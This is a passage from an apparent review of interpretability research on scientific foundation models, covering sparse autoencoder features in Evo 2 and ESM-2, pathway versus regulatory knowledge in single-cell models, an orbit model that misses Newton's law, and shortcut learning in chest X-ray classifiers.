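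Their search for binding motifs was less circular. Transcription factors are proteins that switch genes on or off by attaching to short patterns in DNA. The researchers collected the stretches of DNA around each feature's activity in 1,000 promoters, the regions just before genes, and measured how consistent the bases were at each position:

information = 2 + Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of sequences with a given base. A position that always has the same base carries 2 bits, and one where all four bases are equally common carries 0. Only after ranking features by the sharpness of their patterns did the researchers compare them with a catalogue of known binding sites. They still chose the final examples by hand, but the catalogue didn't determine the ranking.

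The best evidence that Evo 2 uses the structure of genes comes from its response to mutations, not from the autoencoder. Cells read coding DNA in groups of three bases, so deleting one base changes how all the later bases are grouped, while some substitutions leave the protein unchanged. Brixi and colleagues found that the probability Evo 2 assigned to a sequence fell much more after deletions and premature stop signals than after substitutions that left the protein unchanged. Evo 2 also distinguished between organisms whose genetic codes use different stop signals. In the ciliate code, for instance, only one of the three usual signals ends a protein. Evo 2 needed 4,000 to 8,000 bases of surrounding DNA to make this distinction.

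This is a causal test, and it comes closer to testing expert-like use than a match does, because the correct answer depends on the organism. But it doesn't show that the coding feature in layer 26 is responsible. To show that, researchers would need to change the feature and see the predicted DNA change accordingly. Goodfire described its attempts to steer Evo 2 as early.

One feature, f/24278, does respond to edits as expected. It activates just after a mutation that shifts the reading frame or adds a premature stop, and much less after milder mutations. The researchers had searched for a feature that behaves this way, but they measured its response on separate sequences.

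### Whether the prophage feature tracks viruses

A prophage is DNA that a virus has inserted into a bacterium's genome. Brixi and colleagues looked for a model feature that matched prophages, using 100 bacterial genomes in which geNomad, a program that detects viral DNA, had marked them. Feature f/19746 differed most in activity between the marked regions and their surroundings. It was also active on annotated prophages in *E. coli*, including a degraded one.

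Bacteria also store short pieces of DNA from phages and other invaders, which they use to recognise those invaders if they return. These pieces, called spacers, sit between identical repeats in a region called a CRISPR array. Feature f/19746 was active on spacers too, which might mean that it tracks viral origin or that it responds to anything between repeats.

Brixi and colleagues tested this by scrambling the bases in every spacer, which destroyed any viral sequence but left the repeats intact. The feature's activity pattern didn't change, and the feature was also active on the DNA just after the last repeat. They concluded that Evo 2 associates spacers with phages and has not simply memorised phage sequences.

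A biologist would also guess that an unfamiliar sequence between CRISPR repeats came from a virus, so this behaviour is consistent with expert-like inference, but it is equally consistent with a cruder rule, such as responding to whatever follows a repeated sequence. The researchers therefore also kept the spacers and replaced the repeats, using the same scrambled sequence for every repeat in one version and a different one for each repeat in another. A feature that needs real CRISPR repeats should stop activating in both versions, while one that responds to any repetition should stop only in the second. However, their stated conclusion rests on the test with scrambled spacers, which rules out memorised viral sequences but not the cruder rule.

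A rule about repeats wouldn't explain why the feature is active on whole prophages elsewhere in the genome. In *LAMBDA*, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable this activity is on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 prophages that experts had located. The feature marked prophages cleanly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, its smoothed and filtered activity scored 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activity and 0.794 for geNomad.

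Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Evo 2 may have been trained on too little DNA from some groups of bacteria, or that it may spread the prophage category over several features. The feature may also track a broader category. Brixi and colleagues found it active on unannotated regions that contained integrases, enzymes that insert DNA into a genome. Both prophages and other kinds of DNA that move between bacteria carry these enzymes. The wording of the Evo 2 paper became more cautious. The preprint's abstract said that Evo 2 "autonomously learns" biological features, whereas the version in Nature, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), refers to "representations associated with biological features".

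### Missing labels and false alarms

When a feature is active on something unlabelled in the database, either the feature is wrong or the database is incomplete. Biological databases are often incomplete, because finding a functional pattern by experiment is slow. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that by 2025 curators had entered only about 350 patterns in the main database of short functional motifs in complex organisms.

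In one of Simon and Zou's examples, feature f/939 is active on a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. Of the proteins on which the feature was strongly active, all but one had the Swiss-Prot label for it. In the exception, the region around the active position closely resembled the labelled cases, and InterPro, another protein database, listed a Nudix motif somewhere in that protein. This is good evidence that Swiss-Prot was missing a label. Simon and Zou were more cautious about f/9046, which they used to suggest where certain enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium. They relied on the binding sites of one annotated protein and said that the proposed sites needed further validation.

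The Nudix case also shows that finding a missing label isn't necessarily a discovery. A public review of Simon and Zou's preprint asked why Swiss-Prot had no label for the protein, and whether BLAST, a standard program for finding similar sequences, would have supplied one. If so, the feature found something biologists could already have found with ordinary tools.

In *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* (2025), Silberg, Simon and Zou made the checking more systematic. They compared features with more than 20 sources of annotations and used a language model to describe what each feature responds to. They also aligned the three-dimensional structures of the regions where a feature was active, to see whether they had the same shape. They identified at least 491 missing labels this way in CATH, a database that classifies protein domains by structure.

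The structural check is valuable because ESM-2 was given only sequences. If a feature picks out an unlabelled protein and the relevant part of that protein folds like the labelled ones, a shared error is less likely, as when genetic tests supported the Iban distinction between two marang trees. The check is less independent if a program predicted the structure from the sequence, because the same resemblance could then cause errors in both the program and ESM-2.

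Silberg and colleagues also looked at unannotated proteins from environmental samples. Of the 10,240 features, 615 picked out proteins with consistently similar structures, which allowed the researchers to link at least 8,077 of these proteins to better-known ones. The other 94% of features didn't pass this test. Some of them may track properties that don't depend on a fixed shape, which a comparison of structures can't check.

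Lindsey and colleagues checked for false alarms by manually reviewing 305 regions that at least two genome models had flagged as prophages but that were unlabelled in the reference data. They looked for evidence such as genes that build a phage's head and tail.

| Result of the review | Regions |
|---|---|
| Likely phage | 22 |
| Possible phage | 92 |
| Weak phage signal | 113 |
| Other mobile DNA or genomic islands | 47 |
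| Unlikely to be phage | 31 |

Only 7% of the regions were clear cases of missing labels. Most of the rest contained remnants of phages, or other DNA that moves between genomes and resembles phages, so they were not random errors. Most unlabelled hits were therefore not discoveries, but dismissing them all as errors would have missed 22 likely phages.

Missing labels can also lower a feature's measured precision. If a feature is active on 100 proteins and the database labels 90 of them as members of a category, its measured precision is 0.90. If six of the other ten also belong to the category, its true precision is 0.96. Researchers who check only the unlabelled hits can only raise the score. A fair check would also include some labelled hits, in case the database mislabelled them, and some proteins on which the feature is inactive.

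Most of ESM-2's features have no corresponding Swiss-Prot label. Simon and Zou gave the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet examples of proteins that activate a feature, then had it describe the feature and use the description to predict the feature's activity on other proteins. Across 1,200 features, the median correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.72. One described feature tracks the hexapeptide beta helix, a structure with no annotation in Swiss-Prot. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, also trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2. When a feature helped predict a property such as heat resistance but had no known function, they treated it as a hypothesis about an unknown mechanism.

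### Random dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used text models to test the assumption that a feature is meaningful if a description can predict its activity. In a sparse autoencoder, the encoder determines when each feature is active, and the decoder holds the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. The researchers froze one of these parts at random values and trained the rest.

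The table shows typical results. For probing, the researchers predicted a category, such as the topic of a news story, from a single feature. For editing, they tried to change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language spoken there.

| Measure | Fully trained | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
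| Probing (chance is 0.50) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing | 0.72 to 0.74 | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.63 |

The paper's headline comparison is closer, with the baselines scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for trained autoencoders on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The near-ties on interpretability and editing come from a third baseline, whose decoder directions start out random but can change during training if their cosine similarity with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or more. The random start then accounts for at least 64% (0.8²) of a direction's squared length and training for up to 36%, so calling this baseline simply random is misleading.

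A match with a database depends on when a feature is active, so the random encoder is the most relevant comparison for biology. It did clearly worse on interpretability, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7, but its probing score was close to the trained version's. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the close probing score to the size of the dictionary, as Klotz and colleagues did for image models.

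Simon and Zou scrambled ESM-2, which tests whether the matches depend on what ESM-2 learned. Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and randomised part of the dictionary, which tests whether the matches depend on what the autoencoder learned. If 10,240 random features on the real ESM-2 matched 100 Swiss-Prot categories, ESM-2 would still represent those categories, since features from the scrambled model matched none. But there would be little reason to think that the trained features were the units in which ESM-2 works.

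Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features and checked whether autoencoders could recover them. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, three of four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, largely the most common ones. One of the three was BatchTopK, the design used for Evo 2. A missing match is informative only if the method would probably have found one that existed, so if an autoencoder has no feature for a rare biological category, this is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent that category.

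### Untrained models and repeated runs

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson, Farnik and Aitchison trained autoencoders on text models with random weights. The features got interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. This result is compatible with Simon and Zou's control because the two studies measured different things. A feature that responds to one word is easy to describe, and a random network can have such features for the same reason that the scrambled ESM-2 had features for single amino acids. The scrambled model had no features for domains and binding sites, which depend on how amino acids are combined.

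This criticism therefore doesn't undermine the matches with domains, but the matches with single amino acids are weak evidence. Claude's descriptions are harder to judge because their score resembles the one on which random networks did well, and Simon and Zou report their scrambled control only for matches with databases and amino acids.

Paulo and Belrose raised a different problem in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). They trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values. For one large autoencoder trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. The older design that Simon and Zou used was more stable across seeds than designs like the one used for Evo 2.

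Instability matters most for claims about individual features. If a second run on ESM-2 produced no feature like f/1503 but a probe could still identify the barrels, ESM-2's activity would still contain the category. Only the claim that ESM-2 has a separate unit for it would be in doubt. For each layer, Simon and Zou also kept only the one of 20 autoencoders that agreed best with Swiss-Prot, so their counts come from a favourable run.

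### Which biological findings hold up

The control with shuffled weights strongly supports the finding that ESM-2 represents many protein domains. Comparable evidence exists for Evo 2 and phage DNA. Lindsey and colleagues trained probes to tell phage DNA from bacterial DNA in 8,000-base fragments, and these scored 0.974 on the trained Evo 2 and 0.704 on a version with random weights. The first score would be misleading on its own because the untrained version also scored high, but the gap between them is clear. This supports the claim that Evo 2 represents the difference between phage and bacterial DNA, but not the claim that it does so in f/19746.

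Evo 2's features for exons, introns and binding sites have weaker support. Brixi and colleagues don't describe comparing them with features from an untrained model or a random dictionary. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, found that Evo 2's autoencoder features were more interpretable than its raw activity for 42 of 55 kinds of human genome annotation, and 26 of these had F1 scores above 0.7. That comparison shows that the autoencoder is useful, but some of the advantage could come from its larger dictionary. The evidence that Evo 2 uses coding structure is stronger because it comes from editing DNA and measuring the model's predictions.

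The finding that CATH labels are missing doesn't depend on whether the features are stable or natural units of ESM-2. If a protein has the fold but lacks the label, the database is incomplete, even if a random feature pointed to the protein. Features that match no known category have the least support, because a database can't confirm them, a good description may not distinguish them from random ones, and another training run may not produce them again. The next step would be to retrain the autoencoder with several seeds, keep the features that reappear, and test in the laboratory what the proteins they pick out have in common.

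## Models of cells and planets that lack the causal laws

An expert who has categorized a case can often predict what would happen if part of it changed. A biologist who assigns a gene to a pathway, a group of genes that work together, may know which other genes would turn off without it. An astronomer who knows a planet's orbit can calculate how it would change if the star were heavier. A model could match the expert's categories and predict well with them, but still be wrong about the effects of such changes. Researchers have tested this in models of cells, checking the answers against laboratory experiments, and in models of planetary orbits, checking them against Newton's law of gravitation.

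### Pathway matches in two models of cells

When a cell uses a gene, it copies the gene into RNA, and the amount of RNA is called the gene's expression. Biologists can measure the expression of thousands of genes in a single cell. Some genes encode transcription factors, which are proteins that switch other genes, called their targets, on or off. To find out what a gene does, biologists can knock it down, meaning they reduce its expression, and see which other genes' expression changes.

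Geneformer and scGPT learned by predicting parts of the expression profiles of about 30 million and 33 million cells, without labels for pathways or for which genes regulate which. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained a sparse autoencoder on every layer of each model and listed the 20 genes on which each resulting feature was most active. A feature counted as a match if its list overlapped with a group of genes in any of five databases more than expected by chance. Matches made up 52.4% of Geneformer's 82,525 features and 31.0% of scGPT's 24,527.

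One feature in Geneformer's first layer, for example, is most active on MKI67, CENPF, TOP2A, CDK1 and AURKB, genes that cells use when they divide. But this standard for a match is easier to meet than a high F1 score. If a pathway contains 50 of 2,000 genes, a random list of 20 genes would include an average of 0.5 genes from the pathway, and the chance of including five or more is roughly 1 in 10,000. A feature with five would be a clear match, even though 15 of its top 20 genes lie outside the pathway. The atlas also lacks a random baseline, so it doesn't show how many matches an untrained model would produce.

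Kendiukhov next tested whether the models use their features. In Geneformer's layer 11, Kendiukhov switched off 50 well-matched features one at a time and measured how the model's predictions changed:

ratio = |average change at the feature's own genes| / |average change at all other genes|

A feature's "own genes" are those in the database group it matches. The median ratio was 2.36, and 30 of the 50 features had ratios above 2. The highest ratio, 114.5, was mostly due to a tiny denominator, since the average changes were 0.208 and 0.002.

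These results are good evidence that Geneformer's predictions depend on the features. They are weaker evidence that it uses them as pathways, because a feature is active mainly on its own genes, so switching it off disturbs the model mainly at those genes. In scGPT, the median ratio was 0.98, and no feature scored above 2. But Kendiukhov hadn't kept the cells' original expression values and entered 1.0 for every gene instead. An scGPT feature that depends on expression levels is very unlikely to have behaved normally, so this result is only weak evidence about scGPT.

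### The knockdown test

The most important test used a published experiment in which researchers had knocked down genes in K562 cells, a human leukaemia line. Kendiukhov chose 100 of the knocked-down genes, ran 20 cells for each through Geneformer, and looked for features whose activity differed clearly from that in undisturbed cells. Of the 100 genes, 48 encode transcription factors with known targets in TRRUST, a database of regulatory links. If Geneformer's features reflect regulation, knocking down a factor should change the activity of features whose top genes include many of that factor's targets.

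| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Knockdowns that changed at least one feature | 92 of 100 |
| Factors that changed features tied to their known targets | 3 of 48 |
| The same, after retraining the autoencoder on more tissues | 5 of 48 |

Geneformer's activity almost always changed when something had happened to the cell, but the features that changed seldom corresponded to the factor's targets. They did so for 6.2% of factors, below the 30% that Kendiukhov had set as the standard for success.

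The first autoencoder had learned only from leukaemia cells, which might not vary enough to reveal many regulatory programs. Kendiukhov therefore trained another on a mixture of leukaemia, immune, kidney and lung cells. The number of factors that passed the test rose from three to five, but none of the original three (MAX, PHB2 and SRF) passed again. A real signal should have replicated better. If each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, two or three of the 48 factors would be expected to pass by chance.

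### Why genes can match a pathway without regulation

Genes are co-expressed when their activity rises and falls together. Pathway databases group genes that work together, and a cell often needs such genes at the same time. A model that learns only which genes are co-expressed can therefore match many pathways, even if it hasn't learned which genes control which.

Suppose that gene T encodes a factor that switches on genes A and B. Now suppose instead that A switches on T, and T switches on B. Either arrangement can produce exactly the same statistics in undisturbed cells. All three genes are co-expressed, and among cells with the same level of T, the levels of A and B are unrelated. The arrangements differ only when someone intervenes:

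| | T switches on A and B | A switches on T, which switches on B |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed cells | All three rise and fall together | All three rise and fall together |
| Knock down A | T and B stay the same | T and B fall |
| Knock down T | A and B fall | B falls and A stays the same |

A model trained only on these three genes in undisturbed cells could predict B accurately from A and T, but its data would not favour either arrangement. A biologist would probably put the three genes in the same pathway under either arrangement, so a feature active on all of them would match the database. Data from real cells are more informative, because different tissues switch on different regulators, but much of what a model learns from is still co-expression.

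### How much the failed test shows

The knockdown test could have missed some regulatory knowledge. TRRUST lists only a fraction of real targets, so a feature might respond correctly and still count as a failure. Each knockdown changed 2.54 features on average, and the test used the top 20 genes for each feature, so it compared only about 50 genes per knockdown. Kendiukhov tried only one dictionary size, so retraining on more tissues can't establish Kendiukhov's conclusion that the problem lies in Geneformer and not in the autoencoder. Kendiukhov also did not run the knockdown test on scGPT.

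Even a true target may not change when its regulator is knocked down. In a companion study, *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, Kendiukhov (2026) notes that cells can compensate for the loss. The study therefore separates the task of recovering known regulatory links from that of predicting which genes respond to a knockdown.

This study used Geneformer's attention links instead of features, so the autoencoder's limits don't affect it. To predict responses, Kendiukhov scored each gene by the strength of its attention link to the knocked-down gene. The accuracy measure was AUROC, the probability that a gene that responded scores higher than one that didn't, where 0.5 is guessing. Attention scored 0.704, and a simple correlation between the two genes' expression scored 0.703. A gene's variance in expression between undisturbed cells scored 0.881, although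 that variance is the same whichever gene is knocked down. Adding attention to a predictor based on three such simple statistics lowered its score by 0.0004.

Attention did better at recovering known links, but much of that success also came from expression levels. The study's preprint, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), reports an AUROC of 0.66 for recovering TRRUST links in leukaemia cells. When Kendiukhov removed what simple expression statistics could explain, the AUROC fell to 0.54, losing about three quarters of its margin above chance (0.5). The remainder could be a small amount of real regulatory information.

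In a third study, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) switched off features and recorded which later features changed. Some of the resulting chains resemble real biology, such as one that leads from DNA damage to a halt in cell division. In Geneformer, 52.9% of links between labelled features joined two that shared at least one database term. But some pairs share more than 100 terms, so sharing one is an easy test to pass. Every link also runs from an earlier layer to a later one because of how the network is built, so its direction need not reflect cause and effect in a cell. When Kendiukhov checked predicted directions of change against knockdown data, 56.4% were correct, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

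A simulation can avoid the problem of the incomplete list of targets, because its designers decide which genes regulate which. In *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) simulated cells with 128 genes and trained a version of scGPT on them from scratch. They then added a module to predict the effects of perturbations and trained the combined model on a million perturbed cells. To see what its predictions relied on, they used attribution, which traces an output back through the network and estimates how much each input contributed to it.

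When scored against the whole network, one kind of attribution recovered direct targets modestly better than chance. The raw difference between perturbed and unperturbed cells did much better, so the data contained regulatory information that the model had not captured. The researchers then simulated a laboratory that knows only which of the six most responsive genes are direct targets. The attributions easily beat randomly chosen genes, but they did no better on the true network than on rewired networks in which every gene kept its number of regulators and targets. They had identified genes that respond strongly but had not distinguished direct targets from genes further downstream.

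Biologists often want a model's predictions, whatever its internal features. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models and two other deep-learning models with deliberately simple methods. None of the seven predicted the effects of changing one or two genes better than the simple methods did. According to a review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, foundation models do win on some measures in more recent benchmarks, and the matter is unsettled. Overall, there is much better evidence that Geneformer represents pathways than that it represents regulation, but it may still have some regulatory knowledge.

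### A model that predicts orbits

Biologists don't have a complete list of regulatory links, but physicists do have the law that governs simple orbits. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

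Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that predicts orbits acquires anything like Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. It became very accurate. Its average squared error 100 steps ahead was about a thousandth of the error from assuming a planet stays where it is.

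They then developed the inductive-bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some patterns over others when the data leave several possibilities open. Someone who thinks in Newton's terms should generalise from a few examples by using masses, positions and velocities, which together make up the system's state. Unlike the probes used on BERT, this one looks at how a model learns new tasks. For orbits, the procedure is as follows:

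1. Create 100 small datasets, each with 100 examples. In each dataset, the answer is a different simple function of the state.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each dataset.
3. Give all 100 copies the same new orbits and record their answers.
4. For each pair of orbits, measure how close the answers are across the copies.
5. Do the same with an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state directly.
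6. Compare the two. If the model generalises from the state, it should give similar answers to the pairs of orbits that the oracle treats as similar.

The transformer did badly, often giving similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

Vafa and colleagues also tested directly whether the transformer had learned the law of gravity. They fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, using the true force at 1% of the observations, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it to predict the strength of the force across thousands of simulated systems and summarised its predictions with symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which leaves out distance.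 The same search recovered Newton's law all five times from the predictions of an oracle that used the true state, so the task was feasible.

The researchers describe the transformer as behaving as if it had a different law for each sample. A simpler interpretation is that it had no law at all. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, and if the predictions are irregular, that formula will change with the sample. Under either interpretation, the transformer predicted orbits accurately without learning Newton's law. A version trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses also failed to learn it, although its force, proportional to m₁/eʳ, did weaken with distance.

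In a smaller test, the researchers gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions and ten true force values, without labelling them as forces. Most of the models' predictions were poor too. Newton's law had presumably appeared many times in their training text, so the difficulty was recognising that it applied. Newer models may do better.

### What the model may have learned instead

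Vafa and colleagues tested models on Othello, a board game in which different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. They trained the models to predict the next move in a game, then gave each board a random label of 0 or 1 and fine-tuned copies of the models on small sets of labelled games. They scored the models on whether they gave the same label to different move sequences that produce the same board, and on whether they told different boards apart. Both scores were rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

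The transformer's top choice was a legal move 99.9% of the time, but it scored only 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for separating different ones. A transformer that started the labelling task from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained transformer was especially likely to confuse two boards if they allowed the same legal moves. Grouping boards this way makes sense for a model trained to predict moves, but players don't group them this way to plan ahead.

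Training on games still taught the transformer something useful about the board. When the researchers fine-tuned it to report which colour had more pieces, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the version that started from random weights. A model with a low score on the inductive-bias probe may therefore still have information about the state, but it doesn't readily generalise from the state when it has only a few examples.

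### A shorter memory produces Newton's forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit model failed because of how Vafa and colleagues had set it up. The model received positions as tokens, with each coordinate divided into 7,000 bins. At the start of training, its representations of neighbouring bins were no more alike than those of distant ones, so it had to learn the layout of space from scratch. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had learned this layout only roughly. A model without an accurate layout can't calculate distances well, which it needs to do to calculate the gravitational force.

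They therefore trained new transformers on plain coordinates, adding noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions a transformer could use, then probed its activity for two kinds of quantity. The table shows how well a linear probe recovered each one, where 1 is perfect.

| Past positions available | Newton's forces | Shape of Kepler's ellipse |
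|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, a transformer can fit an ellipse to the path so far and continue the curve. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse this way, but they are enough to calculate the next step from the force:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at the same speed, and the last adds the pull of gravity. To predict well from two positions, the transformer has to compute something equivalent to the acceleration.

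This is a strong reply to the claim that transformers can't learn Newtonian quantities, but a weaker one to Vafa and colleagues' main finding, because Liu and colleagues in effect told the model which information to use. Their problem was also easier because the sun had the same mass in every system, whereas Vafa and colleagues varied it between 0.5 and 5 times the mass of our Sun. The short-memory model would have failed on the original data because two positions aren't enough to determine an unknown mass. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes and didn't test whether the model would apply the force to a new problem.

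### Sharing a category without sharing its inferences

Experts use a category both to group cases and to decide what they can infer about them. These two uses don't always go together, as with the physics student who put momentum problems in a pile called "Conservation of Energy". The long-memory orbit model shows a subtler mismatch. Its ellipses are a real expert category, and it probably assigns planets to the right ones. But if the Sun's mass suddenly doubled, then by Newton's law the Earth would move onto an ellipse whose length is two thirds the width of its present, nearly circular orbit, and a year would last about 140 days. A model that only extended the old ellipse would still predict a year of 365 days.

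Geneformer's pathway features seem to be in a similar position. They could help a biologist recognise a dividing cell, because this requires only that certain genes tend to be active together. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also found that classifiers built on scGPT and a similar model relied on established marker genes far more than chance would explain when identifying types of blood and brain cells. Co-expression may be enough for sorting cells. But a pathway match is little help to a researcher looking for a drug target, who needs to know which gene to suppress in order to change the others.

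Kendiukhov suggests adding knockdown experiments to the models' training, which would supply the evidence needed to distinguish the two arrangements of genes A, B and T. However, the simulated model had trained on a million perturbed cells and still did poorly at identifying direct targets. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) leaves open whether larger predictive models will discover mechanisms by themselves, and recommends building the search for explanations into their design. The orbit experiments suggest one reason prediction alone may not be enough. Liu and colleagues' long-memory transformers predicted future positions more accurately than the short-memory ones, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating forces from two. Training that rewards only accurate prediction would therefore have favoured Kepler's ellipses over Newton's forces.

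## Medical image classifiers that relied on the wrong signs

A medical image classifier can predict a diagnosis from signs that have nothing to do with the disease, whereas the long-memory orbit models predicted a planet's path from the path's real shape. These classifiers are usually neural networks trained on X-rays or photographs labelled with a diagnosis. Because the labels supply the expert categories, a classifier that agrees with doctors hasn't rediscovered those categories, and its agreement is weak evidence about how it reaches its answers.

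A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data for a reason an expert would not accept. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers found shortcuts in several chest X-ray classifiers that had scored well on standard tests. The methods that exposed these shortcuts still work on newer classifiers.

### Pneumonia and the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether a pneumonia classifier would work at a hospital it had not been trained on. They trained a network on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks an X-ray with pneumonia above one without, was 0.931 on new patients from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on 3,807 X-rays from Indiana.

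Much of the 0.931 could have come from recognising the hospital. Pneumonia appeared in the labels of 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays, most of which came from patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, but only 1.2% of the NIH's. In the test set, about 92% of the X-rays with pneumonia therefore came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, with ties counting as half, scores

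0.92 × 0.80 + ½ × (0.92 × 0.20 + 0.08 × 0.80) ≈ 0.86

This rule uses only the hospital where an image was taken, so it cannot distinguish one image from another within a single hospital. The network also did much worse within single hospitals, scoring 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

A second network, which Zech and colleagues trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, was right for over 99.9% of X-rays from both places. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. But the network could identify the hospital without the token, since on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH X-ray were each enough to do so with at least 95% certainty.

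A network that can recognise the hospital may not use that information to predict pneumonia, so Zech and colleagues also experimented with the training data. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, each with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at the NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
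|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network seemed to perform on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on, and the worse it seemed to perform on those from Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia. The rise in the other scores is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital to predict the diagnosis.

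Training at one hospital might not have solved the problem. A network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from its ward X-rays every time, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. Zech and colleagues did not notice until they looked through the images that the two departments used different makes of scanner and that the emergency X-rays had black and white reversed.

### Collapsed lungs and the chest drain

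Testing a classifier at a new hospital won't expose a shortcut that comes from standard medical practice. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which shows up clearly on later X-rays. Those X-rays are still labeled "pneumothorax", so a classifier can learn to identify the condition by the drain.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports signs that a network trained on the NIH images relied on chest drains, a treatment for collapsed lung (pneumothorax), to detect the condition. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. A radiologist then checked every pneumothorax case in the test set and found a drain in 80% of them. The network's AUROC was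 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The overall figure of 0.87 didn't show that the network was weaker on the patients who most needed a diagnosis, since an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal and a treated one is usually harmless.

The drain very likely explains much of the pneumothorax gap, but this isn't proven, because nobody removed the drain from an X-ray to see whether the answer changed. Untreated cases may also be harder to see, which could explain some of the gap. In the same study, a hip-fracture network detected 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of subtle ones, with no known shortcut involved.

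The radiologist's review worked because someone who knew what a drain meant could see the pattern. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried an automatic method, which grouped the pneumothorax cases by the network's internal activity. In the group with many errors, 17% of the cases had drains, compared with 84% in the group with few errors. The method separated subgroups much less clearly in a set of bone and joint X-rays. According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), hidden subgroups are still a problem in medical imaging, partly because the ones that matter don't always match the information developers have about patients.

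### COVID-19 and the source of the X-ray

Early in the pandemic, many developers trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built a dataset the same way, with 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. They built a second dataset from hospitals in one region of Spain, expecting it to contain fewer shortcuts.

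*Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024), a doctoral thesis with a fuller version of the study, reports that the network trained on the first dataset had an AUROC of 0.992 on held-out images from the same sources and 0.76 on the Spanish images. The network trained on the Spanish images fell from 0.995 to 0.70 on the first dataset. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so each network lost about half or more of its margin over guessing. Nine other network designs showed similar drops, including three built specifically for COVID-19.

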